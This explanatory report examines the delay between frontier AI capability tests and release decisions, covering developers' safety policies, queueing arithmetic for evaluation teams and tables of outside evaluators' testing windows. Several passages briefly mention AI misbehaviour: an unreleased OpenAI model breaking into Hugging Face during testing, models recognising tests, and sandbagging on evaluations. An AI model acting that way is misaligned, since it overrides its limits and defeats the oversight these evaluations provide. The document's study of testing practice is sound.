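# The delay between frontier AI capability evaluations and release decisions

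## What happens between a capability result and a release decision?

Companies test frontier AI models before release, and the testing takes time. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The best-known families are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developer's staff measure what a new model can do, attack it to find its faults, and add *safeguards*, which are measures that limit harm, such as classifiers that catch dangerous requests, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Someone with authority then approves or refuses the release.

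A *capability result* is a finding from a test about what a model can do, for instance that it can carry out a network attack unaided. A *release decision* is the choice to release the model, release it to a limited group, hold it or cancel it. The time from the result to the decision is the *decision delay*, and the time from the decision until the public can use the model is the *rollout delay*. People who argue about whether safety procedures slow AI down are often talking about different parts of this period.

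Company policy, more than law, still determines most of the order of events, though California and the European Union now impose legal duties. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies typically name *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards or a halt. They also create *gates*, points in development that a model may pass only after a stated test, safeguard or approval.

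Histories of staged release usually start with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI showed samples of the full model's writing but released only a much smaller version, because it feared uses such as mass-produced fake news. It released larger versions in May and August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), came out on 5 November, when OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. OpenAI staged this release mainly by model size, whereas developers today more often give the same model to a few customers first and to everyone later.

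### From training run to general release

The order below is typical rather than fixed. Stages overlap, and a model can go round some of them several times.

| Stage | Who does the work | What it produces | What can send the model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on snapshots | The developer's evaluation staff, sometimes outside evaluators | Early capability results | A result close to a capability threshold |
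| Tests on the final candidate | Mostly the same people | A completed evaluation | A result past a threshold, or a late change to the model |
| Red-teaming of the model | Staff, outside experts, automated attackers | Failures, with the steps that reproduce them | A serious failure that more training could fix |
| Safeguard tests | Safeguards staff, outside bounty hunters | An estimate of how hard the protections are to beat | A reliable way round them |
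| Written risk report | The developer's subject experts | An argument about the remaining risk | A gap in the evidence |
| Approval | An advisory group or officer, then executives | The release decision | Refusal, or a request for more tests or safeguards |
| Limited release | Product and security staff, selected customers | Evidence from real use | Misuse, or faults that testing missed |
| General release | Product staff | Access for the public or any paying customer | A serious incident |

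The first capability result usually comes during training, from tests on a *snapshot*, or checkpoint, which is a version of the model saved partway through. Testing this early gives developers time to prepare safeguards. But later training can add abilities that the snapshot lacked, so developers can conclude little about the finished model from a reassuring result, though an alarming one is harder to dismiss.

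OpenAI has recently given outside evaluators access at this stage. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire can work with its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the work, that access can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does.

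Some safety checks now also take place during training. After one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its Sol model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing required at roughly 20 per cent. Classifiers sample every token (a word or piece of a word), and the target is to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. In September 2026 OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Any delay from these checks comes before a final candidate exists, so a count that starts at the completed evaluation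 leaves it out.

Evaluators then repeat the tests on the version the developer plans to release, and the results depend heavily on how hard they try. A model may fail a task when given only a question but succeed with tools, better instructions and more attempts. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that since October 2024 the company has asked testers to match the effort it would expect from real adversaries. This takes longer than running a fixed set of questions. If engineers change the model afterwards, the results no longer describe the version due for release, so evaluators have to rerun at least some of the tests.

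*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model or its safeguards fail. Which one fails affects the release timetable. If the model itself behaves badly, it may need more training and then more testing. If an attacker finds a *jailbreak*, a trick that gets dangerous help past the safeguards, engineers can often fix the classifier without changing the model.

Developers can also test safeguards without waiting for a particular model. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks, against its biological-weapons classifiers. It compared the findings with those of its own automated red-teaming system. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reported that it had met its goal of having an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the bounty participants combined. This is Anthropic's assessment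 of its own system, but if that assessment is correct, a developer could find in-house much of what had taken nearly five months of outside bounties to find.

Developers then write up the findings, commonly in a *system card* published with a major new model, which describes the tests and their results. Anthropic also writes reports that cover many models at once, such as its *Risk Report* (2026). The report's chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, builds an argument from eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In a section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Reviewers can challenge specific steps in an argument of this kind, and a weak step can lead to another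 round of tests.

A release decision can have several outcomes. OpenAI's internal advisers may recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. In practice, a developer can also choose a *limited release*, which gives access only to selected customers or partners and lets the developer collect evidence from real use. A *general release* gives access to the public or to any paying customer. Even after a general release, a developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up the trained model.

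Developers also put many models into *internal deployment*, meaning use by their own staff and systems, before this process finishes. Internal deployment can begin well before a release decision.

### Five dates, several delays

Measuring a delay takes two dates, and a release offers at least five to choose from. The example in this table is invented.

| Date | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
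| First capability result | A test first shows the ability in question | 1 March |
| Completed evaluation | Evaluators finish testing the final candidate | 10 April |
| Release decision | The responsible person approves, limits or refuses release | 20 April |
| Limited release | The first outside customers get access | 24 April |
| General release | The public gets access | 3 June |

The decision delay here is 50 days and the rollout delay is 44, so general release comes 94 days after the first result. An executive counting from the completed evaluation could truthfully say that approval took ten days. A customer who heard about the limited release and waited for an account would count 40 days.

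Some of these numbers can change even if the release date doesn't. If the evaluators had tested an earlier snapshot and found the same ability on 1 February, the decision delay would have been 78 days instead of 50, with every other date unchanged. A developer that tests early will therefore look slower on this measure than one that tests late, but the longer delay is not good evidence that it is more cautious or more burdened.

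The date of a first capability result can be ambiguous. It might be the day a script produced a score or the day somebody senior accepted what the score implied, and weeks of argument can separate the two. Anthropic's policy uses the second kind of date, regardless of when the tests took place. Under it, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any model it has already analysed in public.

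GPT-2's release decision is also hard to date. OpenAI released the full model 264 days after announcing it. Nearly all of that recorded time is rollout delay if the decision was the February choice to withhold the model, but decision delay if it was the November choice to release it. The public record does not show how long OpenAI had known about the model's abilities before February.

Developers normally publish the dates of limited and general release, since they announce both to customers. They seldom publish the date of the first capability result or the date an executive approved the release. A system card often appears on the day of release, so its date is little help in working out when testing ended. Anthropic's Risk Reports describe the company's models as of a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication, but that date doesn't show when the models were tested.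 An outsider can therefore usually measure the time between limited and general release but must rely on the developer's account for the rest. In one exception, OpenAI disclosed in August 2026, before releasing its Astra model, that Astra might have reached the company's highest threshold for cyber capability.

### When tests are due

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model counts as High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development. Training can therefore continue after a High result while staff work on the safeguards, but a Critical result can stop training as well as release.

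OpenAI described that framework as the foundation of its approach in May, when it published a separate document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), but announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. On 18 November, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of its current practice in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review comes before each move to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges in the account that its requirements slow releases, but gives no figure for how much.

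Anthropic has moved from scheduled tests to scheduled reports. Its first policy, in 2023, set a three-month interval for comprehensive assessment. In October 2024 the company changed this to every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better methods) or every six months of accumulated improvements after the main training. It said the three-month interval had pushed teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. Version 3, of February 2026, completely rewrote the policy. Under version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explicitly not with each new model.

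When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those already covered, it must publish a separate analysis of that model. The wording doesn't require any interval between the analysis and the deployment, so Anthropic could comply by releasing both at the same time.

Google DeepMind's rules are based on *critical capability levels*, its name for thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, which was still the newest listed in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* in July. The company commits to checking for these levels throughout a model's life. Google DeepMind (2025), a post later extended to cover the new version, explains that the company uses "early-warning evaluations" and applies some protections before a model reaches a critical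 level. The April revision also added *tracked capability levels* in certain domains. This policy is the loosest of the three on timing, since "throughout the lifecycle" sets no particular day for a test.

### Who advises and who decides

All three companies make the release decision internally. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders from several teams, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides. A board committee also has a role.

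Anthropic's experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the assessment and any deployment plans that follow from it. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions between reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in choosing the board, learn of the report after it is approved. They must approve it themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already create.

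Outside review comes later still. Anthropic requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past its threshold for automating AI research and is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions. The Trust may request a review at other times. The reviewer receives the report within a week after the board does and has 30 days to comment publicly. A review on this schedule cannot delay the company's decision, though it can embarrass the company. Anthropic writes that it would like the review to be finished before the board sees the report, and may require this in the future.

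Less is public about Google DeepMind. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body approves a documented *safety case* before broad deployment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ConductAtlas is a tracking service, and its summary is weaker evidence than the framework itself. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April changes, welcomes the tracked levels but says that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

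### No minimum time

None of the three appears to set a minimum number of days between a capability result and a release. A model can be released when the tests are in, the safeguards look adequate and the responsible people agree, which might take a day or might never happen. Even the strongest of these promises was conditional. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. The length of such a pause would have depended on how quickly engineers could build the protections. In version 3, Anthropic's firm promises to delay depend partly on what competitors do, although the company adds that it may pause in other cases too.

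At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a waiting period in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Once Anthropic has trained a model that goes beyond the current frontier, its researchers must wait 14 days before using that model in work meant to improve the capabilities of later ones. The rule does not restrict release, so it would allow customers to have such a model on the first day. In practice they will wait, because Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company's leadership made that decision separately, and no clause of the policy fixes how long the pause lasts.

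The mathematician Olle Häggström thought the 14-day period absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei himself calls the rule an experiment and a small first step. Unlike the gates on release, the rule sets a specific number of days, so a company that starts using its model on day nine has broken its commitment.

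## When does an approval stage add time, and when does it not?

No company policy fixes the number of days between a capability result and a release, so the wait depends on how a developer arranges the work. A four-week test can delay a release by four weeks, by much more, or not at all. Engineers worked out the reasons long before frontier models existed, mostly while trying to explain why cars were late and factories were slow.

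Suppose a developer's new model needs 14 days of internal tests, 28 days of tests by outside evaluators and 7 days for approval. All of this developer's numbers are invented, and real testing times vary a good deal between releases.

### Running the tests side by side

If each step starts only when the one before it has finished, approval comes 49 days after training ends. But the outside evaluators can start without the internal results. If both groups start on the day training ends, the outside tests finish on day 28 and approval comes on day 35. If the developer gives the outside evaluators a snapshot 21 days before training ends, approval can come on day 21.

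| Arrangement (invented example) | Internal tests end | Outside tests end | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | Day 14 | Day 42 | Day 49 |
| Both groups start when training ends | Day 14 | Day 28 | Day 35 |
| Outside tests start on a snapshot 21 days early | Day 14 | Day 7 | Day 21 |

The outside evaluators do 28 days of work in every row. In project management, the *critical path* is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and only a delay on this path postpones the end date. In the last row, the path runs through the internal tests and the approval. Each extra day of internal testing would delay the release by a day, but the outside evaluators could take 35 days without delaying it. Cutting the outside tests would not bring the release forward, even though they are the longest item on the list.

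With the early start, the evaluators test one version of the model and customers get another. The evaluators can use their spare week to repeat the most important tests on the finished model. But if they discover on day 7 that the finished model is different enough that they must repeat everything, they finish on day 35 and approval comes on day 42, a week later than if they had waited for the finished model. If this happens with probability q, the average total is 21 + 21q days, so the early start is faster on average than the 35-day arrangement as long as q is below two-thirds. This comparison leaves out the evaluators' own time. Every full repeat takes them another 28 days, which they could have spent on a different model.

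Manufacturers face the same choice when they decide whether to start making tools for a part before its design is finished. Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney (1997), in *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities*, set out when such overlap makes sense and warned that careless overlap can raise costs and lower quality. *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* gives the example of a mould, which a factory may make exactly to specification and still have to remake when the design changes. The decision depends on how early the design settles and how much finished work a late change would ruin. By that standard, it makes more sense to evaluate a snapshot from the last week of training than one from before the engineers trained the model to use tools.

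Rework can take up as much as half of all engineering capacity, according to *Exchanging Preliminary Information in Concurrent Engineering*, which draws on fieldwork at a German carmaker. The share is probably lower for AI, because rerunning an automated test costs much less than remaking a mould. However, repeating a study with human volunteers costs about as much as running it the first time.

### The same number of releases, later

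Suppose the developer finishes training a model every 42 days and uses the slowest arrangement, which releases each model 49 days after training. Models that finish training on days 0, 42 and 84 come out on days 49, 91 and 133, so releases are still 42 days apart. The developer releases about one fewer model in the year it introduces the tests, and the same number as before in each later year.

*Throughput*, the number of models released per unit of time, stays the same because different people can work on different models at once. While executives consider one model, internal testers are already working on the next. This holds as long as no shared stage takes more than 42 days per model, and the longest stage here takes 28.

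If a single team had to carry out all three steps, one model at a time, it would need 49 days per model and fall another week behind with each one. The tenth model would wait 63 days before anyone looked at it. In the long run the developer would release one model every 49 days, a seventh fewer than before. Knowing that approval takes 49 days therefore doesn't tell an outsider whether it reduces the number of releases. (Actual release rates also depend on how many models a company chooses to train.)

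The example assumes that nobody is needed on two models at once. In practice, safeguards engineers might still be fixing a classifier for one model when the next one needs them. In *From Project to Process Management*, Adler and colleagues (1995) modelled a product development organisation as a network in which engineers are workstations and projects are jobs that move between them. At any moment, a project is either being worked on or waiting. They observed that most planning tools assume projects are independent, and so overlook the competition for staff.

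### Queues for a shared team

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects three averages:

L = λW

Little's law is L = λW, where L is the average number of models in process, λ (lambda) is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average number of days each one spends in process. If a model arrives every 42 days and waits 49 days, the developer has 49/42, or about 1.17, models in process on average. *Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) presents the law as useful to managers, but outsiders could use it too. If a company releases a model every 42 days and has two finished models in process on average, its average delay must be 84 days.

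Little's law suits a company that releases a handful of major models a year better than the many results in queueing theory that describe long-run averages. In *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, Little argued for using the law over finite periods, where it is numerically exact, for instance when nothing is in process at the start or end of the period.

The law alone doesn't predict how long a model will wait. For a single team that takes models in turn, a common estimate is Kingman's approximation, which Hossfeld (2021) sets out together with an upper bound:

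mean wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × τ

In this formula, τ (tau) is the average time the team needs per model, and ρ (rho) is the share of time the team is busy, which equals τ divided by the average gap between arrivals. The term cₐ² measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and cₛ² measures how irregular the testing times are. Each is a *squared coefficient of variation*, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. A value of 0 means perfect regularity, and 0.25 means the standard deviation is half the mean.

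The outside evaluators need 28 days per model, and this example assumes a value of 0.25 for both kinds of irregularity. If models arrive every 42 days on average, the team is busy two-thirds of the time, so ρ/(1 − ρ) is 2 and the mean wait is 2 × 0.25 × 28 = 14 days. If models arrive 40 per cent more often, every 30 days on average, ρ/(1 − ρ) is 14 and the mean wait is 98 days, seven times as long.

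| Average gap between models (invented example) | Share of time the team is busy | Mean wait before testing starts | Average number of models waiting or in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 67% | 14 days | 1.0 |
| 35 days | 80% | 28 days | 1.6 |
| 30 days | 93% | 98 days | 4.2 |
| 29 days | 97% | 196 days | 7.7 |

The team has enough time for the work in every row. It falls behind when two models arrive close together or one test takes longer than expected, and it catches up slowly when it has little free time. If models arrived at even intervals and every test took exactly 28 days, no model would wait.

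Daley's upper bound, as given by Hossfeld, limits the mean wait to 21 days for the 42-day gap and 105 days for the 30-day gap, so the approximation isn't far too low. But these are long-run averages. If the queue starts empty, the average wait would take years to reach 98 days, and the developer would probably hire more evaluators or drop some tests long before then.

If models arrived every 30 days, hiring a second team would cut the mean wait from 98 days to about 2, provided that either team could test any model. This estimate uses Whitt's extension of the formula to several parallel teams, given in the textbook appendix *Non-Markovian Queues and Approximations*. Testing snapshots early lengthens the queue. If the evaluators had to repeat their full tests for half of all models, they would need 42 days per model on average, so they would have no free time even if a model arrived only every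 42 days.

Outside evaluators can work for several developers that don't coordinate their training schedules. If these developers tend to submit their models at about the same time, arrivals become more irregular. In the 42-day case, raising cₐ² from 0.25 to 1 lengthens the mean wait from 14 days to 35, even though the evaluators receive the same number of models.

Loch and Terwiesch (1999), in *Accelerating the Process of Engineering Change Orders*, studied how a carmaker approved design changes to a vehicle's climate control system. A change took weeks or months to get through the process, and occasionally more than a year, even though the work itself typically took no more than two weeks. Changes spent most of the process "sitting on someone's desk".

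To explain this, Loch and Terwiesch built a simplified model of the process with 20 changes arriving per week. Each change needed about 5 hours of work but took 56 working hours, or almost a week and a half. An engineer who ran computer simulations and was busy 92.5 per cent of the time accounted for 25 of those hours. Another 20 came from the project manager, who needed only ten minutes per change but made decisions once a week. Because the manager approved about 20 changes at once, a backlog formed at the purchasing specialist, which increased the delay there from one hour to eight.

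Small changes to this arrangement saved a lot of time. Letting the simulation engineer work up to two hours of overtime in busy weeks and go home early in quiet ones cut the engineer's step from 25 hours to 14. Having one person check costs, approve changes and order parts cut those steps from 28 hours to 10.

The comparison with AI is limited because a carmaker handles a stream of small changes, whereas a frontier developer has few major releases and can call a special meeting for any of them. If the developer's approval panel met only at fixed two-week intervals, a model ready at a random time would wait a week on average for a decision that might take an hour.

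### When a model fails

So far every model has passed. Suppose instead that each attempt at the outside tests fails with probability 0.2, and that each failure adds 42 days, 14 for repairs and 28 for the retest. The average number of failures per model is 0.2/(1 − 0.2), or 0.25, so the mean added delay is 10.5 days.

Hardly any model has a delay close to the 10.5-day average. Eighty per cent pass at the first attempt and are not delayed. Another 16 per cent are delayed by 42 days, 3.2 per cent by 84 days, and the remaining 0.8 per cent by 126 days or more. If a schedule allows 10.5 days for delays, most models will not need the extra time, and the 20 per cent that fail the first attempt will need at least a month more.

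Such a gate is also hard to judge from its record. Ten models in a row would pass at the first attempt about 11 per cent of the time, so ten such passes are weak evidence that the gate never stops a model. Similarly, one long delay doesn't show that the gate usually causes delays.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, so it underestimates the mean delay if the models that fail are hard to repair. If the chance of failure rose to 50 per cent after a first failure, the mean delay would be 16.8 days, although 80 per cent of models would still lose no time. The delay also depends on what failed. If engineers only had to fix a misuse classifier, and the repair and retest took a week, a 20 per cent failure rate would add less than two days on average.

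Retests can delay other models as well. Loch and Terwiesch counted failed changes as new arrivals, and retests can be counted the same way. With 1.25 attempts per model, the outside evaluators spend an average of 35 days on each model instead of 28. When a new model arrives every 42 days, the mean wait before each attempt rises from 14 days to roughly 35, so a model that passes on its first attempt may still be released late because another model failed. When a new model arrives every 30 days, the team has 35 days of work for every 30 days available and can never catch up.

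### Which steps can overlap with training

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes developers' own testing practice. It was published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and represents the view of the companies that do the testing. The report covers tests by the developers' own staff but not third-party assessments or tests of new safeguards, so its figures describe only part of the wait. It is also old for this subject.

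The Frontier Model Forum classifies tests by purpose, and some types take much longer than others. *Relative capability assessments* compare a new model with earlier ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and take days. They are often enough for a model that is only slightly better than its predecessor. *Bottleneck assessments* check for particular skills that experts believe an attacker would need to cause serious harm, such as laboratory skills that a novice would lack. For a model near a threshold, these take from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the candidate model, and longer if the first results are worrying.

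*Threat simulation assessments* simulate large parts of an attack. For example, researchers might give some biology novices access to the model and compare their success at laboratory tasks with that of a group without access. The Forum calls these studies extremely resource intensive and suggests that developers may do better to run them periodically than for each release. A developer that does so doesn't have to wait for the slowest tests before each release, but it relies on results from an older model.

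The table combines the Forum's account with what follows from the nature of each step.

| Step | Can it overlap with training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling, building tests, measuring how well human experts do | Yes | None of this needs the finished model |
| Benchmarks on snapshots | Yes | They give early warning but can't settle what the final model can do |
| Building safeguards | Largely | Developers can prepare for the whole range of likely results |
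| Studies with volunteers | Yes, using an earlier model | Evaluators must then argue that the result carries over |
| Detailed tests for dangerous capabilities | Only in part | The evidence must come from the release candidate or a very similar model |
| Expert review and risk report | Only in part | Authors can draft the argument early but not its conclusion |
| Approval | No | Executives need the completed evidence |

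Testing a snapshot in place of the finished model would allow the most overlap. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are exploring whether they can thoroughly test a snapshot close to the finished model, then use automated measurements to check that later changes stay within acceptable limits. In April 2025 the Forum considered these techniques "not yet reliable" and reported that developers made cautious assumptions about what later training might add. Very early snapshots can also be uninformative, since a model may do badly on a test simply because it has not yet had *fine-tuning*, the later training that teaches it to follow instructions.

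Developers need to start testing for some risks earlier than the release schedule requires. A model that acts on its own or deceives its testers could cause harm while still inside the company, and sophisticated attackers could steal a dangerous model during training. The Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources, by contrast, usually requires wide access to the model, so tests for it can wait until shortly before release.

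Test results can become outdated while a model awaits approval. People keep finding better ways to use a given model, so a few months later it may be able to do things it couldn't do during testing. The Forum suggests that developers allow a margin for this or treat results as valid for a limited time. If the results expire before approval, evaluators have to test again.

The later stages can also overlap with limited release. The Forum says that when early results suggest minimal risk, a developer may give trusted partners access while its staff continue testing. This gives the first customers access sooner without shortening the tests. The Forum advises more caution after a large jump in capability, when a developer may restrict the model to essential teams until safeguards are in place. These models need the most testing, and developers have the least room to overlap it with release.

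### Longer tasks and automation

The Forum's estimate of days to weeks predates much of the recent growth in what AI *agents* can do. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. One of the Forum's examples tests whether a model can find unknown software weaknesses and carry out a complete attack without help. Testing takes longer as agents become able to attempt longer tasks, and adding computers only partly solves this.

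Suppose an evaluation has 40 tasks and the evaluators run each one five times, which makes 200 runs. With enough computing power they can do all 200 at once, so a round takes as long as its longest run. Adding more copies doesn't make a run finish sooner, because each step depends on the one before. Evaluators need several rounds, because they study the failures, improve the instructions or tools, and try again. Six rounds take 12 hours of running time if the longest run takes two hours, and 12 days if it takes two days.

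Then people have to read the results. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, but it might also mean that the model refused, that a tool broke, or that the model deliberately did badly (*sandbagging*). If a record takes 20 minutes to check for a short task and three hours for a long one, checking 200 records takes about 67 hours for short tasks and 600 hours for long ones. Evaluators could save time by using 10 tasks instead of 40, but this would roughly double the margin of error.

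Automation can shorten much of this work. Software can run benchmarks, score answers, flag records that a person should read and repeat old tests on a new snapshot. It can also search for jailbreaks, as Anthropic's automated red-teaming system does. The Frontier Model Forum expected more automation to help streamline testing but gave no estimate of the time saved. It also noted that automated tests often don't give a full picture of a model's capabilities. Automation does little to shorten a two-day run, a laboratory study with volunteers or an extra week of deliberation by an executive.

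How much time a faster test saves depends on whether there is a queue. With models arriving every 30 days, shortening the outside tests from 28 days to 21 would also cut the mean wait before they start from 98 days to about 12. For the developer that gave its evaluators an early snapshot and had no queue, the same change would save no time, because those tests already finished with a week to spare.

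## How long do evaluators get before a release?

Since mid-2024, outside evaluators whose testing time is on record have mostly had between three working days and four weeks to test a model before release. This period is called the *evaluation window*, and it was 28 days in the invented example. Developers don't have to announce it, and outsiders learn about it mainly from single sentences in system cards and evaluators' reports.

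The Substack post *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects such sentences for models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, but asks anyone who needs verified information to check the original documents. Most rows in the table below are secondhand from this post, and the last column names the document it quotes. The exceptions are the figure for Claude Sonnet 4, which comes from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 5.5, which METR (2026) reports for its own evaluation.

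The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government evaluators. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks. A dash marks a missing date.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or testing began | Time stated | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
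| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruiting began August 2022 | None | System card |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Outside testing groups | – | "A number of weeks" | Technical report |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | Early March 2024 | About ten weeks before release (inferred) | System card |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August | 12 days | METR's report |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 September | 6 days | METR's report |
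| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | – | Most of the work in one week | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | – | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | System card |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | – | 15 days, or three weeks | System card; METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Outside evaluators | – | One week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 10 July | Three weeks | METR's report |
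| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 September | 7 days at most | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 4 November | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 13 November | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | CAISI | – | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | – | 3 working days | System card |
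| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | CAISI | – | One week | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo Research | 24 January | None | System card |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 8 days | System card |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | METR | – | 10 business days | METR |

### Days of access and days of work

The times in the table don't all measure the same thing. METR's 12 days with o1-mini run from the day it got access to the day it stopped testing. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR reported how long most of the work took, which could be shorter than the period of access. UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6 are working days. Its eight days with Opus 4.5 are probably calendar days, because eight working days from 13 November would have ended on the day of release.

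Weekends take up a large share of a short testing period. METR's six days with o1-preview ran from a Tuesday to the following Monday, which left at most five working days. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days that included the Easter weekend. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on a Saturday.

GPT-5 has the best-documented timetable. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, after about three weeks of testing. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, four weeks after METR first got access. It is unclear whether METR kept its access until release day.

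The date the developer receives the findings matters most for a release decision. METR described its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as taking two weeks, but it delivered preliminary findings ten days after receiving the first checkpoint. If OpenAI based its decision on those findings, work in the remaining days could improve the published report but not the decision.

Writing and review also take time. METR drafted a summary of its Opus 5.5 results, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the version for the system card. When a system card comes out on release day, all of this has to happen beforehand. So after ten business days of access to a model, several more days may pass in which nobody tests it.

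Neither kind of time measures effort. Two people with four weeks have 40 working days in total, while 20 people with one week have 100. Microsoft put more than 70 experts on red-teaming GPT-5 over several weeks, which was probably far more work than METR's evaluation took. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, though, so it is hardly an independent tester. METR is limited partly by staffing. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it had struggled to hire enough researchers even though it had raised the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* A longer window would help a short-staffed evaluator less if its researchers had to spend part of it on another company's model.

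### Three accounts of o3

Three different testing times have been published for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025, shortly before its release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week with o3. OpenAI then wrote in the system card that METR's work "spanned 15 days", but METR wrote that it did the work "over only three weeks".

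The newspaper's figure is compatible with the other two because it applied to some unnamed testers, and METR was one of several organisations. METR could have had three weeks while another group had five days.

The gap between OpenAI's 15 days and METR's three weeks is harder to explain, and miclchen lists both figures without choosing between them. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI counted working days, since 15 of those make three weeks. OpenAI may instead have counted only the testing behind the results in its system card, while METR included later analysis for its own report. Either way, the figures differ in how they count one organisation's work. The difference between the newspaper's "days" and METR's three weeks doesn't prove that anybody is lying.

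None of the three figures measures how long testing delayed o3. METR may have worked while OpenAI was still finishing the model, in which case much of its testing time added no delay.

### What evaluators leave out

The most obvious effect of a short testing window is that an assessment may not happen. Apollo received a second checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 26 January 2026, ten days before the release, and has indicated it had less time to test than those dates suggest. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop. Anthropic reported in the system card that Apollo "decided to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage, and released the model without one from Apollo.

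Apollo's refusal was at least visible. If Apollo had run a few hurried tests and found nothing, the result might have falsely reassured readers of the system card.

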